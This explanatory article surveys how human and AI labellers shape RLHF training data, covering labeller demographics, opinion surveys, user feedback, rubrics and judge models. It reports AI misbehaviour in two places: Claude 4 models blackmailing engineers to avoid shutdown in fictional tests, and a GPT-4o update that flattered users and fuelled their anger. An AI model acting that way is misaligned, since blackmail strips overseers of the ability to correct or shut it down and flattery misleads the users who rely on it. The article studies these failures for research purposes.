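Such instructions help only when the prompt contains enough clues. One of the paper's illustrative prompts asks for five ways to regain enthusiasm for "my career". The best answer for a bored 30-year-old accountant is probably not the best one for an exhausted 60-year-old nurse, and the labeller doesn't know which of them is asking. Labellers also couldn't see how the output would be used. A page of insults would be harmful from a chatbot but useful to someone building a filter against insults.

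Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labellers may have misjudged what users intended, but they did not measure how often. A developer could measure this by asking the users who wrote the prompts to choose between the same outputs. If labellers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs but with the users on only 65%, then agreement among labellers would overstate how well they represent users. The developer would also need labellers to write down what they thought each user wanted, to separate misreadings from differences in taste.

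Anthropic and Meta had labellers write their own prompts and judge the responses, so the labellers did not have to guess what someone else wanted. But the labellers' prompts may differ from what users ask for.

### Whom InstructGPT followed

Ouyang and colleagues discuss whose preferences they were aligning the model to. First are those of the labellers, who were paid to write the demonstrations and rank the outputs. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases, so the data also reflects their preferences and, through them, those of OpenAI.

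Customers influenced the data by sending the prompts. Many were building products for other people, whose interests may differ from theirs. For example, a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which skewed the group towards those employees' networks. The paper does not claim that labellers, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences, and says no model can match everyone's preferences at once.

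OpenAI surveyed the labellers on InstructGPT and on its earlier summarization project:

| | InstructGPT (19 replies) | Summarization (21 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common nationalities | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% | American 45%, Filipino 30% |
| Women | 44% | 62% |
| Age | 74% under 35, nobody 65 or over | 67% under 40, nobody 60 or over |
| University degree | 89% | 86% |

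Both surveys were voluntary, and about half of InstructGPT's 40 or so labellers did not reply. The published results don't cover income, religion or politics. Still, they show that the labellers were young and highly educated as a group, and that the two teams differed a good deal. The data was more than 96% English, and labellers sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak.

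### What the held-out tests show

OpenAI ran two tests of whether its models had merely learned the habits of particular labellers. In one, it hired *held-out labellers*, who had produced none of the training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did.

For the other, it divided the original labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. They correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by new labellers and 72.4% of those made by the labellers they were trained on. Guessing would give 50%, so the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing (19.6 of 22.4 percentage points) when tested on new labellers.

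This is good evidence that the reward models learned something the labellers had in common, but it reveals little about users. The held-out labellers came from the same vendors as the original ones. The five groups were even more alike, because everyone in them had passed a screening that favoured agreement with the researchers. If nobody in the pool is over 65, for example, dividing it into groups can't show how well a reward model predicts the choices of people over 65.

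The comparison with GPT-3 was also too easy to reveal differences in taste, because GPT-3 often continued a prompt instead of answering it, and nearly anybody would prefer an answer. A harder test would have judges from outside the vendors' pools compare pairs of competent answers that differ in tone or values. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that broader groups of users still need testing.

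### Whose opinions do the models express?

Opinion polls offer one way to compare a model with the wider public. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's US polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each option and compared it with the share of people who had chosen that option, both in the whole population and in 60 demographic groups. They scored the match as follows:

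match = 1 − (cost of turning one distribution into the other) / (number of options − 1)

Moving everybody's answer one step along the scale counts as a distance of 1. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and people split evenly between the first two. A model that always picks the second option is half a step away on average and scores 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83, while one that always picks the last is 2.5 steps away and scores 0.17. The final score is the average over all questions.

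Every one of the 60 groups was closer to the US population as a whole than any of the models was. The two OpenAI models below are davinci, which had only been through pretraining, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained with RLHF:

| US group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
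| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

In the table, the match got worse for every group, but it fell least for liberals and people with high incomes. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. Much of the general fall occurs because text-davinci-003 typically gives over 99% probability to one option, while even people who share a political outlook are divided. On a yes-or-no question that splits a group in half, a model that always gives the same answer scores only 0.5, whichever answer it gives.

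It is unclear how much the labellers contributed to the shift. The groups that OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched best resemble InstructGPT's labellers in some respects, such as education. The models matched people over 65 poorly, and no labeller in the survey was that old. But the models without feedback training also matched older people poorly, so the labellers can't be the only cause. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the company's models without feedback training. Santurkar and colleagues warn against inferring who the labellers were from the models' opinions, because OpenAI has not disclosed who labelled the data for its commercial models. The researchers' instructions could have had as much influence as the labellers' own opinions.

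Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually brought its answers closer to that group's. The improvement was modest and similar for most groups, so the model still matched some groups better than others. The study covers only multiple-choice questions about the United States, and a model may express different opinions in conversation.

Reward models are a step closer to the labels because they learn directly from comparisons. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that they match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting them towards a group's preferences does not solve this. To find the cause, a researcher has to vary the labellers and retrain the model. Chua and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ali and colleagues, which showed that the labellers' demographic make-up, the rating scale and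 the way the developer handles disagreement can all change a model's behaviour.

### Asking a wider range of people

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied which answers people prefer in their own conversations with language models. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Participants wrote their own prompts, so they didn't have to guess what someone else had meant. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt. Participants scored each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect" and continued the conversation with the model whose answer they scored highest. Unlike OpenAI, the researchers gave no guidelines about what makes an answer good, because they wanted people's own views.

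The models' rankings depended on who rated them and on the topic. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics but not in everyday conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. The scores are also noisy, as Ghafouri and colleagues found by looking at people who had scored nearly identical exchanges twice. But Kirk and colleagues also found that people who had asked the same thing still differed in their preferences. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked whether God exists.

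To see what this means for users, the researchers simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew people from the US sample, took the model those people scored highest on average, and calculated how well it suited others. When only men chose, people who weren't men tended to get a model they liked less. When 100 white people chose, the population was on average slightly better off than when a representative sample of 100 chose, but non-white people were worse off.

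No single model was most people's first choice. When the most popular model in the US sample was compared with three others, it ranked first only 45% of the time, while a model picked at random would rank first 25% of the time. Even if labellers represented users perfectly, training a single assistant on their preferences would still produce one that many users would not have chosen.

PRISM probably overstates how much people disagree about ordinary requests, because the researchers asked participants to devote two-thirds of their conversations to personal values or controversial subjects. In a survey beforehand, participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed widely about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54. A labeller in Manila can probably judge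 a bug fix for a programmer in Ohio, but may be a poor substitute for that programmer when the question is about a divorce. PRISM's sample also has gaps, because its participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

### Preferences that labellers cannot express

Hiring labellers with different preferences doesn't help if all the answers they see are alike. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model produces four secular replies, a labeller who wanted a religious one can only pick the best of the four, and the data won't show that preference.

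*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of several everyday requests, participants chose among a model's default answer and three answers the researchers had prepared, two expressing opposite values and one in between. For most requests, the prepared answers differed along one of two dimensions that sociologists use to compare cultures: religious and traditional values versus secular ones, or physical and economic security ("survival") versus self-expression.

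Preferences varied widely among people in every country but not among the 21 models tested, whose English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The models matched the preferences of only 41% of people, even by a generous standard that counted anyone whose scores for both values were at least as high as the models' lowest scores. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, though less strongly, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

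Sampling several answers does little to fix this. When a model generated four answers to the same request, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and one with survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature changes the wording more reliably than the values. Asking one model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

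The team then tested what a model could learn from each kind of data. They used PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o stand in for users who hold a given value by choosing the answers that best fitted it. With independently sampled answers, fine-tuned models barely moved towards the value and won about half their comparisons with the original model, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied answers, they won 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, so these figures don't measure how satisfied real users would be, but they do show that which answers are offered can hide a preference almost completely.

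A model's own outputs may all express the same outlook, so a developer who wants to learn what different users prefer needs some answers that the model would not normally give. This complicates the usual advice to collect on-policy comparisons.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 labellers in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, whereas Anthropic's 2022 dataset is entirely in English and came from 115 people. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. The labellers earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They are much closer to a global user base than 40 contractors were, though they are still paid labellers from a data platform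 and come from only five countries.

### Clicks and votes from users

A company with a popular product can also train on its users' feedback, such as their choices between two replies in ChatGPT. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) argues that users are the best judges of answers to their own prompts, which may be about subjects that no labeller on the project knows. But users have no reason to choose carefully, and a company can't easily check their choices, because it can't make users repeat a comparison and experts can't review millions of private conversations.

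Cai and Li propose showing users one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. The stronger model's reply replaces the expert's choice used to check a paid labeller, and the arithmetic is the same. If careful people pick that reply 70% of the time, someone who is attentive only half the time and otherwise picks at random will pick it 60% of the time. The company estimates each user's attentiveness and trains only on the choices of attentive users.

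A company would need about 60 choices from each user to tell a fully attentive user from one who clicks at random, with a 5% risk of error either way. Users see these comparisons only occasionally, so collecting enough choices would take a long time.

A more serious problem is that unusual taste looks like carelessness. Someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive and find it only slightly better. Or they may be attentive only a fifth of the time, always picking the stronger model then and choosing at random otherwise. Cai and Li point out that the two cases produce identical data. In their main analysis, they assume that all careful users would pick the stronger model equally often, so the filter would discard careful users who like the weaker model's shorter or plainer replies. These may be the users the labellers already represent worst. The paper suggests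 grouping users or taking their prompts into account, which would reduce the problem if the groups captured the differences in taste.

Votes on public websites are another source of feedback, but they measure something else. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes, grouped them into four levels, and had models write answers aimed at each level. When aiming for a higher level, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among the real answers, higher votes were associated with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning.

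The researchers then trained a predictor on the models' answers and used it to pick the most popular of four real answers. It was right about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing. So a model's estimate of what people like is a poor guide to which answers get votes. Votes are also a poor guide to what helped the person who asked, because they come from passing readers, who may reward a joke. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues themselves treat votes as signs of engagement, not direct measures of preference.

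### When people can't see what they are choosing

In emotional support, a pleasant answer can differ from a helpful one. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. It replied to each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models then scored how much each reply comforted the writer, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the writer's account of events and who was to blame.

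The friend and therapist versions were both more comforting than the default. The friend version endorsed the writer's account more and offered fewer alternative views, while the therapist version did the opposite. Yet the 94 US adults who rated a sample of the replies found the two versions about equally helpful, giving the friend an average of 2.87 out of 4 and the therapist 2.78. They also had trouble spotting endorsement when the researchers asked them to look for it. A majority of the ordinary raters noticed a form of endorsement in 18 of the 30 cases where two clinically trained raters had both found it.

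If people like both versions equally, their ratings will not train a reward model to favour or avoid endorsement. Endorsement could still increase for some other reason without the ratings changing.

This evidence has limits. The raters judged replies to strangers, and people in distress might react differently to replies addressed to them. The two trained raters agreed only moderately with each other about endorsement (kappa 0.40). Chi and colleagues also accept that endorsement can be right, for instance when someone really has been treated unfairly. They did not follow up with anyone to see whether the replies helped or harmed them.

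### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which by the company's count 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

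The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But in reinforcement learning, the model trains on a weighted combination of rewards, so increasing the weight of one reduces the influence of the others. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

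A small change in the weights given to two rewards can reverse which answer the model learns to give, even if neither reward changes. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 3 points above the candid one. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.2 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

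OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use. If people reward flattery in training feedback, they will probably reward it in a test too.

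How much the thumbs data contributed is unclear. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and has not published the weights or an experiment that removes the thumbs reward. The update also added newer data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and the company thinks several changes may have combined. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between several default personalities. It also decided that behaviour problems could block a release even when user trials look good.

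### Users or trained labellers?

The case for having users judge outputs is strongest on matters that only they can know, such as what they meant by a prompt, whether the tone suited them and whether the answer solved their problem. When labellers overrule users on these matters, the developer replaces the users' taste with its own. Users also have languages, occupations and beliefs that a team of contractors lacks, and their feedback costs almost nothing to collect.

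Trained labellers are better placed than users to judge an answer when doing so takes effort or detachment. A developer can pay them to check facts, give them a written standard and measure how consistently they apply it. They also judge answers addressed to someone else, so flattery may influence them less. This may explain why agreement with the user counted for less in Community Alignment than in Chatbot Arena. But detachment does not guarantee good judgement, since Chi and colleagues' raters missed much of the endorsement in replies to strangers.

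Labellers who judge what is good for the user need a definition of it, which in practice the developer provides in the instructions. Kirk and colleagues give the examples of people who want a model to seem human, despite evidence that this can harm them, and people who want it to take their side in a political debate, where others would want it to stay neutral. A developer may have good reasons to refuse either request, but it should then say that it is following its own judgement and not the users' preferences.

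Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group, and training models that different groups can adapt to their own values. These measures would help with differences in background, but not with answers that people like at first and later regret. To catch those, a developer could ask users again after a week whether the advice was any good. Fewer people would reply, and they might not be able to say which of a dozen answers had helped them. But for advice about health, money or a marriage, a few late replies may be more useful than many immediate thumbs-up ratings.

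## What is left for people when models can write and rank?

Models now do much of the work that labellers used to do. When developers first got RLHF to work, people were the only practical source of good answers and reliable judgements. Manning's *Synthetic data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes how quickly that changed as models improved. In a lecture that accompanies the book, Lambert says models can now write prompts, write answers, judge which answer is better and check whether an answer is correct.

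Some comparisons don't need a judge. One of Lambert's examples is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". The developer has a model write the poem once with that condition and once without it, then pairs the two as answers to the full request. The first poem is labeled as preferred because the model was given the condition when writing it.

### Models that write demonstrations

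In an early method from 2022, Anthropic gave a model a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model criticised its own answers against the principles and revised them, and Anthropic trained it on this process. In a second stage, a model used the same principles to pick the more harmless of two outputs. According to Anthropic, the resulting model received no human data on harmlessness, though people had written the principles and a few worked examples.

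*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent use of model-written demonstrations at Anthropic. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. The team had Claude write about 10,000 demonstrations in which the assistant resisted similar temptations. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them cut its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The team then instructed Claude to show more of its ethical reasoning in the demonstrations, and removed that instruction before training. The rate fell to about 3%.

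A different dataset did better still with far less text. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Claude wrote each prompt, reviewed it, drafted an answer, and rewrote the answer while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Training on this data brought the rate down to about 1%. When the researchers left out the final rewrite, the rate was 19%. The rewrite is much like the work Meta's content managers did on the Llama 2 demonstrations. People at Anthropic wrote the constitution, designed the steps and measured the results. They needed the measurements because the weaker demonstrations also showed the right behaviour.

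### Models that rank

Lee and colleagues got comparisons from a model by giving it instructions, a prompt and two candidate answers, then reading off the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2". Judge models, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers asked twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. If the judge gives an answer 80% in one order and 60% in the other, the label is 70%, and the reward model trains on that figure as it would on a split vote. Asking the judge to explain its thinking before choosing made it agree with people more often.

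They trained small PaLM 2 models with these labels and with the human labels from OpenAI's and Anthropic's datasets. People then judged the results:

| Model trained on | Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | Replies rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only (SFT) | – | – | 64% |
| Human comparisons | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI comparisons | 71% | 63% | 88% |

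In direct comparisons, neither of the two feedback-trained models did significantly better than the other. Combining both kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone. The large gap on harmlessness may be partly due to differences in instructions, since Anthropic mostly let its workers interpret "harmless" for themselves, whereas the judge model was given a definition in its prompt.

Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. A model judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and people preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT model's 74% of the time. Scoring answers as they are produced avoids the problem of comparisons going out of date, but no team of labellers could work that fast.

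### Which labels are more accurate?

These results show that AI labels could train a model about as well as existing human ones. They don't show which labels are more often right. The most useful comparison from 2025 and 2026 comes from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project. Liu and colleagues took comparisons that their labellers had already verified and labelled them again in four ways:

| Who relabelled the pairs | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
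|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people together | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples shown to the models | 93% | 84% |

People working alone beat models working alone on both kinds of pair, by 6 points where there was a fairly clear right answer and by 13 where the choice was a matter of preference. Both were scored against the project's own human labels, but those labellers had been allowed to use AI tools. The 93% figure should also be read with some caution, because the models had seen how the same team decided similar cases.

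The result for objective pairs is probably out of date. Liu and colleagues write that models are more efficient and reliable than their labellers on mathematics and code. They report that on JudgeBench, a test made of pairs with a known correct choice, GPT-4o picked correctly 60% of the time and o3-mini, when set to reason at length, 86%. o3-mini got every coding pair right but only 68% of the pairs about knowledge. Both models are old by the end of 2026, and the subjective pairs have no comparable answer key to show whether newer judges have caught up.

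An older study gives a finer breakdown by task. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, had four people judge each of 1,752 pairs and measured how often one person, or a model, matched the majority of three. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Task | One person | Model | Model shown a human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question from a given text | 71.9% | 64.8% | 73.0% |
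| Reasoning over numbers | 74.3% | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| Brainstorming | 62.6% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Summarization | 63.4% | 68.0% | 66.9% |
| All 11 tasks | 67.0% | 66.2% | 67.9% |

On open-ended tasks such as summarization, where people's tastes vary, the model matched the majority's choice more often than an individual did. A model that predicts average taste well can beat most individuals on this measure without being a better judge of quality. On questions with a checkable answer, the individual did better, unless the model had a human-written answer to consult. A demonstration can therefore be useful as a reference for a model that judges outputs, even when no model trains on it.

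Reward models seem to be worse at judging creative writing when a person wrote the better story. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested them on pairs of stories, and they did significantly worse when a person had written the preferred story and a model the other than when models had written both. A language model trained with such a reward would learn to sound more like a model. The test counts the human story as the better one in every mixed pair, which some readers might dispute.

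### Sending some items to people

If people and models are good at different things, a developer can divide the items between them. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method from the research institute Ai2 for choosing this division. The team collected MultiPref, a dataset of over 10,000 comparisons with labels from both people and GPT-4. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict a reward model's score on the RewardBench test from the number of items of each type that had human labels. The types depended on features such as prompt length and the similarity of the two outputs. This let the team try many divisions without training a reward model for each.

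The best mixture used human labels for about 37% of MultiPref and did better than human labels alone. Other datasets showed a similar pattern. Human labels helped most on moderately difficult items, such as requests with several requirements or a moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that a model can handle the simple items and that the hardest may be as difficult for people as for the model.

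This is encouraging, but the method chose its mixtures for their expected score on RewardBench, which gave them an advantage over a fully human dataset. Liu and colleagues found that gains above a RewardBench score of about 80 often don't carry over to other tests.

Their own project instead had people verify a small share of the data, which was used to guide and test the models that labelled the rest. It began with 40 million public comparisons, over 99% of which contained prompts or answers written by models. People verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons, and probably only about 100,000.

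The work went through eight rounds. In each, the team trained a reward model on model-labelled pairs and tested it on human-verified ones. Where it failed, they fetched similar pairs from the unverified pool, using this rule:

pairs fetched = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

Here p is the probability that the reward model gave to the verified choice. Each pair the model got wrong led to eight similar pairs being added, while each pair it got right with 90% confidence led to one. Several judge models were then shown similar pairs that people had labelled, and voted on the new pairs.

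After the eight rounds, people labelled no more pairs. The team trained another reward model only on human-verified pairs and used it to filter the millions that were left. A pair was kept if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the rounds or the judge models. About 26 million pairs remained. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and with 92% of its reversals.

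An earlier version of the dataset shows how much the human part mattered. The figures are average scores on tests of reward models:

| Treatment of the data | Score after eight rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, with wrong labels reversed as well | 83.0 |

This fits the team's finding that 12 million uncurated pairs added almost nothing. The value of human labels also depended on what the labellers had to work with. In another experiment, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when labellers had a model's notes on what a good answer to each prompt would need, and 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants. Liu and colleagues concede that they could not afford to run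 the newest reasoning models on the whole dataset, so fully automatic labelling may have more potential than their results suggest.

### What people are hired to do in 2026

There is still demand for human work. A Mercor spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year, 80% of them in the United States. InstructGPT used about 40 contractors. Mercor's contractors grade work such as financial memos and legal briefs against detailed written criteria.

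The fullest account of this work is *You Could Be Next*, a report by The Verge and New York Magazine that 凤凰网 published in Chinese. Its reporter interviewed more than 30 workers. By their accounts, the work is split among several kinds of specialist:

- Some write *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer to a particular prompt, and others grade the rubrics.
- Some write the ideal answer, known in the trade as a "golden output", or set down each step of reasoning that led to it.
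- Some write "stumpers", prompts that the client's current model fails.
- Teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants play the staff of an invented company and produce a hundred or more files for it. Another team then uses the files to set tasks that defeat the model.

One such company was a mining firm considering whether to build data centres. Each item can take hours, and prompts that defeat the current model tie the data to that model, since they may be easy for the next one.

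According to the report, models improved quickly at programming because a computer can test whether code runs. Nobody has such a test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write one.

Working conditions can undermine the human input that buyers pay for. A retail specialist told the reporter that her time limit per task had fallen from eight hours to three and a half. Although vendors ban AI use, she said she had started asking chatbots how to make her stumpers harder, and she then had another chatbot make the prompts look human. In an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), a screenwriter describes losing seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, sometimes while typing a rubric. Workers who change projects this often have little time to learn a client's standards.

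### How a rubric becomes a reward

Manning's summary of Lambert's chapter describes the method: a judge model scores each answer against criteria written for that prompt, and reinforcement learning uses the score. Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit to pay for repainting. A lawyer might write this invented rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that landlords usually can't charge for normal wear | 4 |
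| Points out that the rules depend on where the tenant lives | 3 |
| Suggests asking for an itemised list of deductions | 2 |
| Cites a law or case that doesn't exist | −5 |

The judge model decides whether each line applies, and a program adds up the points:

reward = points earned / highest possible points

An answer that meets the first and third criteria earns 6 of 9 points, or 0.67. Another meets all three but loses 5 points for inventing a case, so it earns 4 of 9, or 0.44. Training then makes answers like the first more likely. If the lawyer had set the penalty at 2 points, the second answer would have scored 0.78, higher than the first. The weights in a rubric therefore depend on a judgement about which faults matter most, and experts can disagree about that as they do about answers.

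As with a demonstration, an expert writes a rubric in advance to convey what a good answer needs. A rubric is less tied to particular words, because many different answers can earn full marks. Like a comparison, it ranks answers that the model itself writes, but the expert doesn't have to see them, so three hours of work can guide training on thousands of answers. Like an absolute rating, a rubric score can also show that every answer to a prompt is poor.

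The weakness is that the model learns to satisfy the list. A fault that the lawyer didn't foresee carries no penalty, and a judge model that can't recognise an invented case won't deduct the five points. Developers also use rubrics to test models, which Advisor Perspectives likens to setting a bar exam. If the training and test rubrics share an omission, the test results won't reveal it.

### What developers disclose

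People still do some of the older work, including choosing between outputs. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that crowd workers help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The section on these workers doesn't give their number, instructions or pay, or the share of the comparisons they made.

Workers can add little to the public record, because vendors refer to projects by code names and to the buyer as "the client", and contracts forbid workers to describe their tasks. The reporting shows that many such jobs exist and what kinds there are, but it can't establish how much any particular model depends on them. It is also not public how often developers check the models' labels against people's.

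### Do AI labels inherit human errors?

Judge models learned from text that people wrote and, in many cases, from human feedback, so one objection to AI feedback is that it passes on the errors of earlier labellers, with no new evidence to correct them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) warns that bias or overconfidence in the judge can distort what the trained model learns. In one such case at Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues used the company's preference model to select demonstrations, and the result was even worse than with their first filter, which had brought only a modest improvement. They think the preference model shared Claude's poor sense of proper behaviour in those situations.

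Judge models may also acquire preferences from sources other than labellers' comparisons, though. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, AI feedback made answers longer, just as human feedback did, although the judge models had never been through reinforcement learning. Their preference for longer answers may have come from demonstrations or ordinary text.

Defenders of AI feedback argue that models label more consistently than people. Lambert's chapter gives the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. This understates human bias, since people share a preference for confident and agreeable answers. But the rule still explains why consistency helps less than it seems to, because random errors harm a reward model less than repeated ones.

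Judge models are not always consistent either. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared judge models' choices between research hypotheses with scientists' ratings. The models' performance varied significantly with the wording of the question, such as whether it asked if B was better or worse than A. A developer can reduce this variation by asking the question in several ways and averaging the results, as Lee and colleagues did with the order of the answers.

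A developer can check a judge model against a small sample labelled by experts, then change its instructions and relabel everything overnight, whereas retraining hundreds of labellers takes weeks. But a small sample is much better for measuring average accuracy than for finding consistent errors on rare kinds of request. If a judge is right 80% of the time, its accuracy measured on 400 expert labels will have a margin of error of about 4 points. If it is always wrong about one kind of request that makes up 2% of the data, the sample will contain about eight examples, which will lower its score by less than that margin. The experts also have to be reliable. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that most major RLHF papers gave no figures for agreement between labellers in their descriptions of methods.

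Skywork's results suggest that the objection is right about models working alone, which improved the data only a little, but too pessimistic about models given human examples, which corrected many bad labels. The choice of examples also matters, and the team got more from its labellers by directing them to cases where the reward model failed. A developer could similarly send people the pairs on which judge models disagree. This would miss errors that all the judges make with confidence, so someone would still have to look for those deliberately, as the people who write stumpers already do.
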